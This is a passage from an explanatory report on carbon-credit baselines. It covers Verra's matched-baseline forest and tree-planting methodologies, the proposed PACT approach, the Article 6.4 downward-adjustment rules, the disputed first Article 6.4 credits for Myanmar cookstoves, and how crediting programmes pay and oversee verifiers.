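Forest management projects traditionally relied on a forecast, often decades ahead, of when the owner would otherwise have cut down the trees. Isometric, a crediting programme, links such forecasts to concerns about over-crediting. Verra's *VM0045 Improved Forest Management Using Dynamic Matched Baselines from National Forest Inventories* (2025) replaces the forecast with data from the US Forest Service, which regularly remeasures permanent plots across the country.

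The developer sets up permanent sample plots in the project. For each one, it searches the national inventory for plots in the same ecological region with the same forest type, origin (planted or natural) and ownership (public or private). If fewer than 50 plots qualify, the developer has to search a wider region.

The developer then ranks the candidates by Mahalanobis distance, a single measure of how much two plots differ across several characteristics. The characteristics include the age and size of the trees, the stock of commercial timber, the slope, and the distance to a road. The ten closest plots form the baseline for that sample plot, and a plot at half the Mahalanobis distance gets twice the weight.

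A test then checks whether the project's plots and their matches are similar on average:

standardised difference = difference between the two averages ÷ typical spread within the groups

The result must be 0.25 or less for every characteristic. If the trees average 60 years old in the project and 65 in the matched plots, with a standard deviation of 25 years in both, the difference is 0.2 and the match passes. If the matched trees averaged 68 years, the difference would be 0.32, and the developer would have to repeat the process with fewer matches per plot.

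Verra gives a worked example of the next step. One inventory plot held 325.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit of area when the project began, down from 430.3 tonnes seven years earlier, a loss of 14.9 tonnes a year. Two other plots also lost carbon, and seven gained it. The weighted average for the project's first year is a loss of 1.0 tonne. If the matching project plot gained 2 tonnes that year, the developer would earn credits for 3 tonnes before deductions.

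The measurements behind that first-year figure all date from the project's start or earlier. The Forest Service returns to each plot every five to seven years in the eastern United States and every ten in the West, so the baseline is always some years behind. If timber prices fell just as a project began, its matched plots would still show the heavier logging of earlier years, and the project would receive too many credits at first. Verra says spreading each measured change over several years reduces the effect of the delay. Later measurements would lower the baseline, but they wouldn't cancel credits the developer had already sold.

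The delay also matters because the developer still has some choices. It can set a maximum difference for any characteristic, add further characteristics, and decide whether to exclude plots that belong to other carbon projects. The inventory is public, so the developer can see how much carbon each candidate plot has recently gained or lost before making these choices. In principle, it could try several permitted combinations and keep the most profitable. To limit this, the rules require the developer to justify the optional settings and forbid it to drop plots for reasons they don't list. Once the match passes, the developer must keep the same plots and weights for the whole crediting period, unless a plot becomes unusable.

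ACR (2025) has its own tool for forest management projects, which re-evaluates the baseline after the fact throughout the crediting period.

### The performance benchmark for planted trees

A tree-planting project has to show how much of its new growth would have happened anyway. Verra's *VM0047 Afforestation, Reforestation, and Revegetation* (2025) uses a stocking index to estimate this, which can be any satellite measure that tracks the carbon in vegetation, such as canopy height.

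The developer divides the project into equal plots and picks at least 30 at random. It looks for control plots under the same government, in the same broad type of ecosystem, with the same class of land tenure and the same access to tree-planting subsidies, and initially within 100 kilometres. From these, it selects the plots whose stocking index was most similar on at least three dates over the ten years before the project. The match must pass the same 0.25 test as in VM0045. The developer then measures the index every year on both sets of plots and calculates:

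performance benchmark = yearly rise in the index on control plots ÷ yearly rise on project plots

Suppose the index rises by 0.01 a year on the control plots and 0.05 on the project plots. The benchmark is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the growth would have happened without the project. If field measurements show that the trees absorbed 100,000 tonnes, the developer can claim 80,000 before other deductions.

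Two statistical rules can override this calculation. If the two rates of growth are not significantly different, the benchmark becomes 1 and the project earns nothing. This protects buyers from paying for a difference that may be due to chance. But if growth on the control plots is not significantly above zero, the benchmark becomes 0 and the developer can claim all the project's growth. The second rule can therefore give the developer credit for natural regrowth that is real but too patchy for the sample to confirm.

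The original version of VM0047 also needed a correction for control plots that lost vegetation. Their losses could make the benchmark negative, and the formula then credited more carbon than the project's trees had absorbed. Verra's *Corrections and Clarifications to VM0047 Afforestation, Reforestation, and Revegetation, v1.0* caps the credited amount at the measured growth.

Developers choose the plot size, the stocking index, the number of controls for each project plot and the provider of the satellite data. In May 2026, Verra announced that it had vetted three data providers, Sylvera, Kanop and Chloris Geospatial, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra announces vetted trio of data providers for ARR methodology benchmarks* (2026). Projects can use other providers, and Verra and the verifier still review the data for each project.

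Some tree planting projects need no comparison land. A developer who plants no more than 50 trees per hectare, without changing how people use the land, can count the trees and measure a sample of them.

### PACT as a way to issue credits

The algorithm that Swinfield's team used to evaluate old REDD+ projects is also part of a proposal for issuing new credits. The Cambridge Centre for Carbon Credits, a university research group, calls each credit a Permanent Additional Carbon Tonne, or PACT. Under its draft rules for tropical moist forest, *PACT Tropical Moist Forest Accreditation Methodology v2.0* (2023), an evaluator would estimate the number of credits by measuring how much less forest a project lost than its matched pixels, then adjusting for leakage and for how long the carbon is likely to stay in the trees.

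The developer would not choose the controls or run the match. Canopy PACT, a charity spun out of the university, has already evaluated every REDD+ project in tropical moist forest that it considers auditable. In *The world's most rigorous way to qualify carbon removals*, the charity promises to stay free of financial incentives and to use open data and algorithms so that others can repeat its calculations. It also offers to advise buyers, and its independence will depend partly on who pays for such services.

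| | VM0045 | VM0047, with control plots | PACT, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison land | Plots in the US forest inventory | Satellite plots, at first within 100 km | Satellite pixels in the same country and ecological region |
| Who runs the match | Developer | Developer or its data provider | Outside evaluator |
| Who measures the comparison land | US Forest Service | Developer's data provider | Outside evaluator, from public maps |
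| Main choices left to the developer | Maximum differences, extra characteristics | Index, plot size, number of controls, provider | None in the match |

The evaluator would still have to choose the maps and the characteristics to match on. Swinfield and colleagues suggest considering results from several methods rather than PACT alone, which would make any one evaluator's choices matter less.

### The first credits

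| Date | Project | Methodology | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Family Forest Carbon Program, Central Appalachia, United States | VM0045 | 18,326 |
| April 2026 | Brazil Cerrado 1 | VM0047 | 230,120 |
| September 2026 | Paracel, Paraguay | VM0047 | 191,809 |

The Appalachian credits were the first under VM0045 to carry the Core Carbon Principles label, according to Verra (2025). The American Forest Foundation developed the project with support from The Nature Conservancy. The first version of VM0045 came from the Family Forest Carbon Program, which the same two organisations created. The foundation, which knows small woodlands well, also helped Verra with the later versions, so it has helped write the rules that determine its own credits.

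The Brazilian project is restoring degraded cattle pasture and expects to remove about 7.3 million tonnes over 20 years, according to Verra (2026). *Paracel ingresó al mercado voluntario de carbono* (Escobar, 2026) is the source of the figure for Paraguay. Together, the three projects account for about 440,000 credits, roughly 0.2% of the number companies retired in 2024. Other developers have earned credits under ACR's rules, and ACR (2026) reports that the Hodag Forest Project received the first labelled forest management credits under any programme.

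Verra's two announcements cite no independent estimates of what the projects achieved, and nobody appears to have published a test of these credits like the six evaluations of old REDD+ projects. The evidence for ex post baselines therefore comes from research on the method. Swinfield and colleagues cite studies that found matching and similar techniques reliable on simulated landscapes, where the true rate of deforestation was known. But those studies don't show how the techniques perform when a developer with a financial interest chooses the settings.

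### Unpredictable income and noisy estimates

A fixed baseline lets investors estimate a project's income before they commit money. An observed baseline makes that harder, because the number of credits also depends on what happens to other people's forests. In the beef example, the project would get credits for only 50 hectares if the comparison forest lost 250, though its costs could be the same.

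Swinfield and colleagues reply that ex post baselines would not delay payment, because developers already wait for monitoring results before receiving credits. This addresses the concern about when developers are paid, but not the concern about how much. VM0047 helps a little by requiring an advance estimate based on how the control plots grew in the previous decade, though developers can't earn credits from that estimate. Someone has to bear the risk that the threat to a forest fades, and a fixed forecast puts that risk on the buyer.

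Madhavapeddy (2026), who helped found the Cambridge group and co-wrote the synthesis of REDD+ evaluations, argues in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* that higher prices would make the risk bearable. He reports that a rainforest project in Sierra Leone cost about £73 per tonne under PACT, even after an adjustment for carbon that might later escape, compared with about £1,100 for a company that captures carbon dioxide from the air. Ordinary REDD+ credits sell for about $5 to $15. His argument depends on buyers caring whether credits represent real carbon savings.

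Estimates for single projects are also noisy, so Swinfield and colleagues suggest buying credits from several projects or issuing fewer credits where the estimate is uncertain. VM0045 takes the second approach. Its deduction equals the margin of error, as a percentage of the estimate, minus 15 percentage points. A project with a 40% margin of error would lose 25% of its credits, while VM0048 deducts at most 5% for uncertainty in past clearing.

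Buying from several projects works less well if programmes never count negative results. Suppose two projects achieve nothing, but random differences in the controls make one appear to save 100 hectares and the other to lose 100 more than expected. The average is zero, which is correct, but a programme would credit the first project with 100 hectares and usually take nothing from the second. Swinfield and colleagues included negative results when they calculated the tenfold overclaim. A programme that issued credits on the same estimates would need to carry losses forward or deduct enough credits to make up for ignoring them.

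### Displaced logging and hidden differences

If loggers leave a project and cut trees on its control plots instead, those plots lose more trees, and the developer gets credits for damage the project caused. VM0045 excludes inventory plots within 1.6 kilometres of the project, a narrower buffer than PACT's 5 kilometres. But Swinfield and colleagues acknowledge that a buffer may not be enough, because changes in supply can affect forests much further away.

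Logging displaced through a national timber market is less likely to distort the controls, since each plot would receive only a tiny share of it. The extra emissions still occur, so the programme has to deduct them separately. VM0045 compares the timber removed from the project with the timber removed from its controls. It deducts 10% of the shortfall if the reduction in harvest is temporary, and 20%, 40% or 70% if it is permanent.

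Hidden differences between landowners are harder to fix. A family that joins a forest management project may never have intended to sell its timber. VM0045 has to match the family's woodland with other private land, which can include land owned by timber companies that may log more often. The project would then earn credits for avoiding logging that the family had never planned. This is the same adverse selection that affects forecasts. Measuring the baseline afterwards corrects for changes that affect both groups, such as a fall in timber prices, but it can't reveal what the owners who joined would have done otherwise.

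A similar problem could affect tree planting. A farmer whose pasture is failing has more reason to join a planting project than one whose pasture is productive, and trees may return to abandoned pasture without any planting. The two farms may have looked the same in satellite images for the past ten years.

Isometric compares protected forests only with similar forests where companies are already logging. That comparison is fair only if someone would have logged the protected forest too, so Isometric also requires evidence that logging would have been legal and practical.

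PACT uses travel time to healthcare as a proxy for access to markets, but this proxy is imperfect in tropical forest. The data date from 2019, when most of the projects had already begun and might have affected transport. Towns with clinics are also not always where people process or ship timber and crops.

### Why avoided deforestation comes last

Technology is no longer the reason for the delay. Madhavapeddy recalls that his colleagues once needed months to evaluate a single area, but he now thinks satellite data and computing have improved enough to monitor every REDD+ project in the world against comparison land. Data is a tighter constraint for forest management, because VM0045 needs repeated measurements on the ground and so far works only in the United States. Verra's draft of version 1.3, *VM0045 Improved Forest Management Using Dynamic Matched Baselines from National Forest Inventories*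 (2026), would allow projects in other countries if their national inventories are good enough.

Swinfield and colleagues suggest two other reasons: developers can't predict how many credits they will earn, and existing projects have a lot to lose. The first matters much less for tree planting. On open pasture where few trees return naturally, the baseline is close to zero, so most of the credits come from growth that the developer can measure. If the benchmark turns out to be 0.2 instead of 0.1, a project that absorbed 100,000 tonnes can claim 80,000 instead of 90,000. In the beef example, by contrast, lowering the baseline from 600 hectares to 400 halves the credits.

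Existing REDD+ developers also based their budgets on the old baselines, and under ex post crediting a developer whose project had not slowed deforestation would have no credits to sell.

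## How does the Paris Agreement's Article 6.4 mechanism set baselines?

The Article 6.4 mechanism still allows baselines estimated in advance, but they must be set below a cautious estimate of emissions without the project and must fall further over time. The mechanism replaces the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), an older United Nations crediting system that closes at the end of 2026. Countries can count the new credits towards their Paris Agreement targets.

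### The Supervisory Body and its experts

The countries in the Paris Agreement, known as the Parties, adopted the mechanism's basic rules in Glasgow in 2021, according to the UNFCCC's *Rules and Regulations*, the UN climate convention's index of the documents. A Supervisory Body turns those rules into detailed standards, approves methodologies, registers projects and accredits verifiers. It therefore does much of the work of both a crediting programme and the ICVCM, its closest private counterpart.

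UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026), the report of a July 2026 meeting, lists seats for 12 members and 12 alternates. Regional groups of countries agree on the nominations, and terms last two years. Members publish statements of any conflicts of interest for each meeting.

A Methodological Expert Panel assesses methodologies and drafts some of them. The secretariat, the convention's permanent staff, prepares documents and runs public consultations. A second panel examines auditing firms and recommends which the Supervisory Body should accredit as verifiers. According to UNFCCC's *Twenty-first meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026), a verifier may not sign a contract with any developer, financier or consultant with whom it has a conflict of interest.

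Each project also needs approval from its host country, which decides whether another country or an airline may use the credits. UNFCCC's *Application of the requirements of Chapter V.B (Methodologies)*, in force since October 2024, lets a host country tell the Supervisory Body which baseline approach it wants and ask for a stricter baseline than the methodology would give. By late July 2026, countries had set up 129 national authorities for the mechanism, but only 69 had submitted information on whether they met the conditions for hosting projects.

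A host country, a project developer or the Supervisory Body can develop a methodology. The expert panel then makes a recommendation, and the Supervisory Body decides. So developers can still write the first draft of the rules for their own projects, as they can under Verra. In July 2026 the Supervisory Body asked the secretariat to consider publishing proposals as soon as they arrive, so that outsiders could work on them with the proposers.

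### Three ways to set a baseline

UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, which took effect on 16 May 2025, requires every methodology to start from one of three approaches:

- **Best available technology.** The baseline uses the emissions of the cleanest technology that people in the area can already buy, that normally covers its costs and that is environmentally sound. If households could afford a cleaner stove without help from credits, the baseline would use that stove's emissions and not those of an open fire.
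- **Ambitious benchmark.** The baseline is the average of the best performers among comparable activities, and the group may include at most the top 20%.
- **Past emissions.** The baseline starts from existing or historical emissions. The methodology can estimate them from a site's own records, a control group, a model or default values.

To illustrate the benchmark, suppose there are ten cement plants of equal size. A typical plant emits 800 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, and the two cleanest emit 600 and 640. The benchmark is the average of the two cleanest, 620. A new plant that emits 560 would earn credits for 60 kilograms per tonne, compared with 240 if the baseline were the typical plant's emissions.

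The first two approaches leave less room to pick a favorable comparison, because one figure can apply to a whole sector. The UNFCCC encourages such standard baselines for this reason, warning that choosing baselines project by project can lead to overestimates. Whoever proposes a methodology must justify their choice of approach and can use past emissions only where data on similar activities are limited. A host country can also make best available technology compulsory for a sector.

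Small choices within an approach can greatly change how many credits a project earns. In July 2026, while reviewing a draft methodology for household stoves, the Supervisory Body asked the panel whether the median of the best performers would be more representative than the average when the data are heavily skewed. If five top performers emit 10, 50, 55, 60 and 65 units, the average is 48 and the median is 55, so using the median would give every developer a higher baseline and so more credits.

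### How the downward adjustment works

If a baseline comes from past emissions, it needs a cut in the first year. The standard method makes two calculations and keeps the lower result:

baseline after the uncertainty cut = past emissions × (1 − uncertainty)

baseline after the minimum cut = past emissions − 10% × (past emissions − expected project emissions)

The uncertainty is the distance between the central estimate and the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval, as a share of the estimate. A methodology may propose another way to set the first cut, but it has to take the 10% minimum into account.

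Suppose a factory has been emitting 100,000 tonnes a year, new equipment is expected to lower that to 60,000, and the uncertainty is 8%. The uncertainty cut takes 8% off the 100,000 tonnes, leaving 92,000. The minimum cut takes off 10% of the expected 40,000-tonne reduction, leaving 96,000. The baseline for the first year is the lower figure, 92,000 tonnes.

After that, the adjustment must grow each year by at least 1% of the baseline emissions in the first crediting year. If that means 1% of the original 100,000 tonnes, the baseline falls by at least another 1,000 tonnes a year.

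The developer must also compare this baseline with a cautious estimate of business-as-usual emissions, meaning emissions without the project. That estimate has its own deduction for uncertainty and must account for policies already in force or due to start. The developer makes the comparison before the project begins and again for each year of results, and the lower figure becomes the baseline for that year. In the table, the estimate starts at 95,000 tonnes and drops to 80,000 in year 4, when a new law requires factories to cut their emissions.

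| Year | Adjusted baseline | Cautious business as usual | Baseline used | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92,000 | 95,000 | 92,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 91,000 | 95,000 | 91,000 | 31,000 |
| 3 | 90,000 | 95,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 89,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 88,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

Over the five years, the factory earns 133,000 credits before any deduction for leakage. With a fixed baseline of 100,000 tonnes, it would have earned 200,000.

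Baselines that use best available technology or a benchmark are not adjusted in the first year because they should already be strict. After that, the downward adjustment grows by at least 1 percentage point a year, as it does for other baselines. Projects with small savings lose the largest share of their credits. If the baseline starts at 100,000 tonnes and the project emits 90,000 a year, the developer earns 10,000 credits in the first year and, at the minimum rate, none by the eleventh. The Supervisory Body can exempt baselines that use these two approaches from the later cuts, for example if a project would otherwise have no reductions left to credit.

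### What the adjustment can and cannot correct

The new deduction covers more than the one in VM0048, which counts only the uncertainty in measuring past clearing. The UNFCCC requires methodologies to consider every cause of uncertainty, including assumptions and models.

In the beef example, the project saved only 200 hectares but would still receive credits for about 369 after VM0048's largest deduction. Under the Article 6.4 formula, an uncertainty of 25%, roughly the figure from Teo and colleagues, would lower the baseline from 600 hectares to 450 and the credited saving to 250. This is only an illustration, because no methodology the Supervisory Body has approved so far covers forest protection.

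The downward adjustment does not fully correct a baseline that is far too high. Suppose cheaper equipment would have brought the factory's emissions down to 70,000 tonnes a year anyway, but nobody accounted for this when setting the baseline. The true saving is 10,000 tonnes a year, but the factory gets 32,000 credits in the first year. The adjustment has reduced the credits from four times the true saving to about three times.

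The yearly comparison with business as usual should reveal this kind of error, and it brings the mechanism closer to the ex post baselines that Swinfield and colleagues want. How often it reveals such errors depends on the methodology, which specifies which parameters developers must update and which stay fixed for the whole crediting period. If the price of equipment is a fixed parameter, the comparison will not reflect the change.

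Developers also supply some of the numbers that determine the cut. Data on a site's past emissions can come from the company that runs it, and the uncertainty estimate can include expert judgement. The minimum cut depends on the developer's forecast of project emissions. If the factory's developer had forecast 90,000 tonnes instead of 60,000, the minimum cut would have been 1,000 tonnes rather than 4,000. The larger uncertainty cut would still apply here, but a developer with very precise historical data, and therefore a small uncertainty cut, could get a smaller overall cut by forecasting higher emissions.

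In July 2026, the Supervisory Body approved a methodology for renewable electricity that uses a "relative" downward adjustment, and asked the panel to add that approach to the baseline standard at the next review. The Supervisory Body adopted a second version of the standard in October 2026.

### Additionality and reversals

A strict baseline doesn't show that a project needed the money from credits, so developers must also show additionality. The main financial test is an investment analysis, which Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* describes as a way to prove that income from credits is vital to a project's viability. Like the ICVCM's test for wind farms, the analysis relies on forecasts of costs and prices.

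Other tools assess how common a technology already is and whether a project would lock a country into equipment that keeps emitting for decades. In July 2026, the Supervisory Body asked the panel to explain why the draft stove methodology used a threshold of 4.5% for the share of target households that already had an equally efficient stove. It also asked whether the panel had considered that households might adopt better stoves at an accelerating pace without credits. In that case, a project that was additional at the start might not be a few years later.

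The argument over reversals lasted longer. The Supervisory Body adopted a standard on them in October 2025, and Carbon Pulse's *PACM players gain new accommodations as pragmatism wins out* (2025) describes the result as a concession to the market on a controversial text. The emissions trading association IETA (2025) had asked for each methodology to set its own rules on how long monitoring must continue after a project stops earning credits. It also wanted to let developers use insurance or third-party guarantees alongside a shared buffer of credits.

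A year later the body adopted a revised standard and a tool for assessing the risk of reversal. It was also considering how credits placed in the buffer should affect countries' accounts for their climate targets.

Stove projects earn credits on the assumption that unburned wood stays in the forest and keeps storing carbon, but someone else may cut it later. In July 2026 the Supervisory Body asked the panel to set out the benefits and drawbacks of applying the reversal rules to these projects.

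### Landfill gas came first

The Supervisory Body approved its first methodology at its nineteenth meeting, in late 2025. The methodology covers projects that collect methane from rotting waste and either burn it off or use it as fuel. Developers can meter the gas they burn, so the result depends much less on a forecast than it does in forest protection. The methodology opened the mechanism to new landfill projects from January 2026 and gave older CDM projects new rules to move to.

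Under the baseline standard, a landfill project may need two baselines, for example one approach for capturing the gas and another for the electricity made from it. The standard also suggests that methodologies could apply a larger downward adjustment to projects that only burn off the gas than to those that use it as fuel.

The question of what would have happened without a project still arises. Some landfills already had pipes that let gas escape or collected it passively, and at its May 2026 meeting the Supervisory Body had to clarify whether and how the methodology applied to them. It also approved a methodology for nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants at that meeting, and one for renewable electricity in July.

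### The first credits

The first credits went to a project from the older Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Through the project, South Korea's Climate Change Foundation distributes efficient wood-burning stoves in Myanmar, with finance from South Korean companies. According to Argus Media's *UN issues first credits under Article 6.4's Pacm* (2026), the project registered under the CDM in 2019 and runs from 2018 to 2046. It had received a provisional issue of CDM credits before it moved to the new mechanism.

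UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) announced the approval on 26 February 2026. According to the notice, the Supervisory Body credited about 40% less than the CDM would have. South Korean companies can use their share of the credits in the country's emissions trading system, which helps South Korea meet its climate target. Myanmar will count the rest towards its own target.

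Argus Media puts the reduction at 41%, to about 42,000 tonnes a year. It attributes most of this to a lower estimate of the non-renewable fraction, the share of saved firewood that would not have grown back. That fraction was 90% in the CDM calculation and 36% in the new one.

That change alone should have cut the credits by 60%, because 36 is 40% of 90. Either other values changed in the developer's favour, or the fraction applies to only part of the calculation. Neither the UN notice nor Argus Media explains the difference.

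Lowering the fraction from 90% to 36% removed a large exaggeration, but it did not establish whether families use the stoves or how much wood they save. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one made by the Supervisory Body's chair, Mkhuthazi Steleki, who said the result ensured that each credit represented a tonne genuinely reduced.

The 40% figure is also a poor test of the mechanism's new baseline rules. The lower non-renewable fraction came from a tool that the CDM had updated in 2025, and neither account attributes any of the reduction to the downward adjustment. The case does support taking such values from a common source. In May 2026 the Supervisory Body adopted its own tool for the fraction, with default values for some countries, and told the panel to add more. A developer who uses a default can't choose a convenient fraction for its project.

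### The dispute over Myanmar

Only the project's participants, the host country and people directly affected could appeal the approval, and they had 14 days to do so. Wider criticism came later, in a June 2026 report by organisations including the Myanmar Policy Institute, Global Forest Coalition and the South Korean group Plan 1.5. They found that institutions controlled by Myanmar's military had carried out the project, according to Global Forest Coalition's *First UN Paris Agreement “High-Integrity” Carbon Credits Linked to Myanmar Junta* (2026).

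Myanmar's military took power in a coup in 2021. *Landmark Myanmar genocide ruling piles pressure onto UN carbon market body* (Munnion, 2026) reports that a ministry under the military's direct control ran the project for all but one month of the crediting period. *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes two ministries that helped distribute stoves and provide household records. An official under European and other sanctions headed one of them until April 2026.

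On 6 October 2026, more than 130 organisations asked the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits immediately and order an independent investigation. Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) says they objected on grounds of environmental integrity, human rights and verification. *130 civil society groups urge UN to suspend first carbon credits* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they wanted further issuance, transfer and use halted, and that they feared the project was benefiting the military financially.

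The complaint about verification matters most for over-crediting, because the number of credits depends on whether people cook on the new stoves every day and have stopped using the old ones. Fighting has at times left auditors relying on a few video interviews, according to The Straits Times. Munnion reports that the verifier, Earthood, has received a third consecutive exemption from site visits. The foundation's local staff monitor the stoves, so without site visits the developer supplies nearly all the evidence the verifier checks.

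The foundation says its monitoring is robust and that the UN approved the remote audits. It points out that the project began in 2018 under a civilian government, and denies that any of the money paid for military activities. It also says that working with government departments doesn't mean endorsing the country's leaders.

Isa Mulder of the think tank Carbon Market Watch told AFP that studies had found systematic over-crediting in stove projects in general. Those findings are a good reason to doubt the Myanmar project's credits, but they are not measurements of that project. The critics have not published an independent estimate of how much wood its stoves save, and the developer's figures have had little checking on the ground, so nobody outside the project can say with much confidence how many of its credits are sound.

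The size of the project is unclear. The Straits Times gives a total of nearly 650,000 tonnes credited, mostly for South Korean companies. At 42,000 tonnes a year, the project would need more than 15 years to reach that total. That total probably covers more stoves or includes credits from the old system.

Some organizations have pulled back from Myanmar without waiting for the UN. Verra paused its projects there in September 2026, citing sanctions and the country's international standing. Korea Electric Power Corporation decided against further projects because of the political risk, and Munnion writes that all but one of the stove project's private investors have withdrawn. These decisions show how risky Myanmar has become for investors, but they are not evidence about the carbon calculation.

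### The Supervisory Body's response

The letter arrived while the Supervisory Body was meeting in Bonn. UNFCCC's *23rd meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026) lists the documents the body approved that week, and none of their titles refers to the Myanmar credits. The documents include two new methodologies for household cooking, one for more efficient stoves and one for switching to other energy sources.

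Arias, Kumbar and Yang (2026), in *New Rules, Old Questions*, note that the groups were still waiting for an answer when the meeting ended on 9 October. They argue that better accounting can't settle everything about stoves. Burning less firewood doesn't necessarily save a forest, since the wood may be dead branches or farm waste, and people who own a stove may not use it. The meeting also approved a tool for sampling and surveys and a note on what verifiers must check in them. These rules are directly relevant to measuring stove use, provided that someone can reach the households.

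The Supervisory Body had still not suspended the credits by 19 November, when the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar's military had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority. In early December, a UN spokesperson told AFP that the body took the concerns seriously and would consider them at a meeting in February 2027, a year after it approved the credits.

The body may have limited options then. In May 2026 it discussed when it might remove a project from the register, and saw merit in having a process for this. But it concluded it needed a mandate from the Parties, and agreed to ask for one in a future annual report. UNFCCC's account of that meeting is about removing projects, and doesn't make clear whether the body could suspend credits it has already issued.

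### The COP31 summit

At least 32 countries rejected the overall agreement at COP31, the UN climate summit held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Other decisions did pass, but the main ones listed in Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) include no change to the Article 6.4 baseline rules.

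Sustainability Online's *Adaptation Fund announces new sources of finance from carbon markets* (2026) reports that the Adaptation Fund will receive new finance from international carbon markets under an agreement at the summit. The Article 6.4 mechanism already sets aside a share of its proceeds for adaptation. In July its Supervisory Body had agreed to treat the fund as an authorised participant, so that each country would not have to approve it.

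Paying for adaptation is a good cause, but it adds another recipient that gets more money when the market issues more credits. The Supervisory Body also charges administrative fees, and in July it acknowledged a gap in its 2027 budget. Like Verra, it needs income from projects and so has some reason to want more of them.

### The interests that remain

Host countries have mixed incentives. A government that lets another country use a credit can't also count that tonne towards its own target, so exporting credits for reductions that never happened makes the target harder to reach. It can protect itself by demanding a stricter baseline. But losing those tonnes matters little to a government with an easy target or no intention of meeting it, and projects bring in foreign money either way. In Myanmar, the government authorised the project, helped to run it and will use some of the credits.

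Buyer countries have less reason to be strict. South Korea can use the Myanmar credits towards its target whether or not families use the stoves. Buyers can also influence the rules. A South Korean member held one of the 12 seats on the Supervisory Body in 2026, under an arrangement to share it with Saudi Arabia. There is no evidence that this affected the Myanmar decision, but the body's safeguards are unfinished. In May it asked the secretariat for proposals on conflicts of interest and conduct, covering its own members and the expert panels. It reviewed a first draft in July and postponed the revised version until 2027.

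Projects carried over from the CDM have the most to lose from strict rules. By the time the Supervisory Body approved the Myanmar credits, host countries had agreed to transfer more than 165 projects. Jain (2026), in *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline*, reported in July that a backlog and the slow arrival of new methodologies were also holding back supply. These projects' developers invested under the old calculations, and according to the UN notice, the transition recognises those investments.

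Additionality is also harder to defend for these projects. The Myanmar project began distributing stoves in 2018, before the Parties had adopted the mechanism's rules, so the prospect of Article 6.4 credits can't have prompted it. The developer may have been counting on CDM credits, in which case the reductions could still be additional. But the transfer then mainly compensates the developer for the closure of the old market, while South Korea counts the resulting tonnes against its own emissions.

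## Who pays the people who check the numbers, and does it matter?

Developers have lost much of their control over baselines, but they still supply other figures, such as stove use in Myanmar and emission factors under VM0048, which verifiers then check. In most crediting programmes, the developer hires and pays the verifier, according to ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), which sets out the views of an expert group on verifiers.

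If a developer and its verifier interpret a Verra requirement differently, the verifier's view prevails, according to Verra's *VVB 101* training slides. But the developer can take its next audit to another firm. Under Gold Standard, verifiers bill separately from the programme, which tells developers to ask verifiers directly about their fees.

Article 6.4's ban on conflict-of-interest contracts limits which verifier a developer can hire, but it is designed for cases where the two deal with each other directly. The Ecosystem Restoration Standard (ERS) may be an exception, because its *Validation and Verification Bodies Performance Evaluation* describes verifiers working under mandates from the programme's secretariat. This suggests that the secretariat appoints them, whoever pays.

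### What programmes earn from each credit

Verra charges developers $0.23 for each tonne they claim (Verra, 2026). The invented forest project with the inflated baseline claimed 210,000 credits, so it would pay Verra $48,300. With an accurate baseline, it would have claimed 30,000 credits and paid $6,900.

Verra used to charge the levy on credits issued, at $0.20 each in an earlier version of its *Program Fee Schedule*. In January 2025, it switched to charging on tonnes claimed. Suppose the developer claims 210,000 tonnes and Verra's reviewers approve only 30,000. Under the old levy, that decision would have reduced Verra's revenue by $36,000. Under the new one, Verra still collects $48,300 if the developer issues all 30,000 credits, because the charge rises to $1.61 per credit.

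This is an improvement, but Verra still has reasons to want more credits. It collects the levy when it issues credits, so it would apparently earn nothing from a claim it rejects outright. It also charges $0.02 for each credit transferred, retired or cancelled. In 2026 it tested a paid fast track for reviews, with a fee based on how many credits the project expected to earn, according to ESG Post's *Verra trials fast-track queue for carbon project reviews*. By contrast, the fee for a VM0048 baseline depends on the project's area and does not rise with the baseline.

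Gold Standard's *Fee Schedule* (2025) lets developers pay cash or give up a share of proceeds. The cash price is $0.25 per credit, so Gold Standard would collect $52,500 on 210,000 credits, compared with a $2,000 fee for reviewing the project's performance. ACR (2026) charges nothing to issue a credit but collects a fee on each one at a separate step called activation.

### Reforms to baselines and reforms to payment

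Most of the reforms changed how someone calculates or approves the baseline, and left the developer to hire the verifier.

| Reform | Change to the estimate | Change to payment or to the choice of verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Core Carbon Principles | Conditions on methodologies | Programmes must use accredited verifiers and monitor their work; developers can still hire and pay them |
| VM0048 | Verra's providers supply the baseline | Developers pay Verra for the baseline, and still hire the verifier |
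| VM0045 and VM0047 | Comparison land replaces the forecast | Developers still hire the verifier |
| Article 6.4 mechanism | Downward adjustment | No contracts between verifiers and developers who have a conflict of interest |
| Verra's 2025 levy | None | Verra charges for tonnes claimed instead of credits issued |
| ACR's rotation rule | None | Developers must change verifier periodically |

ACR requires developers to change verifiers after five years of reporting or five verifications, whichever comes first. Its *Clarification of Validation and Verification Body Rotation Requirements* (2025) explains how this applies to projects with one or several reporting periods. Verra's *VCS Version 5* (2025) will require many forest projects to reassess their baselines every five years, starting with those that apply for registration from January 2027.

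Programmes have also begun to watch verifiers more closely. Gold Standard scores every audit report and looks especially closely at a verifier's first five jobs. Verra launched a monitoring programme in 2024. Its staff sit in on some audits and give each verifier a scorecard at least once a year. The scorecards are private, but Verra has published summary results for reviews it closed in 2025, partly to help developers choose a verifier.

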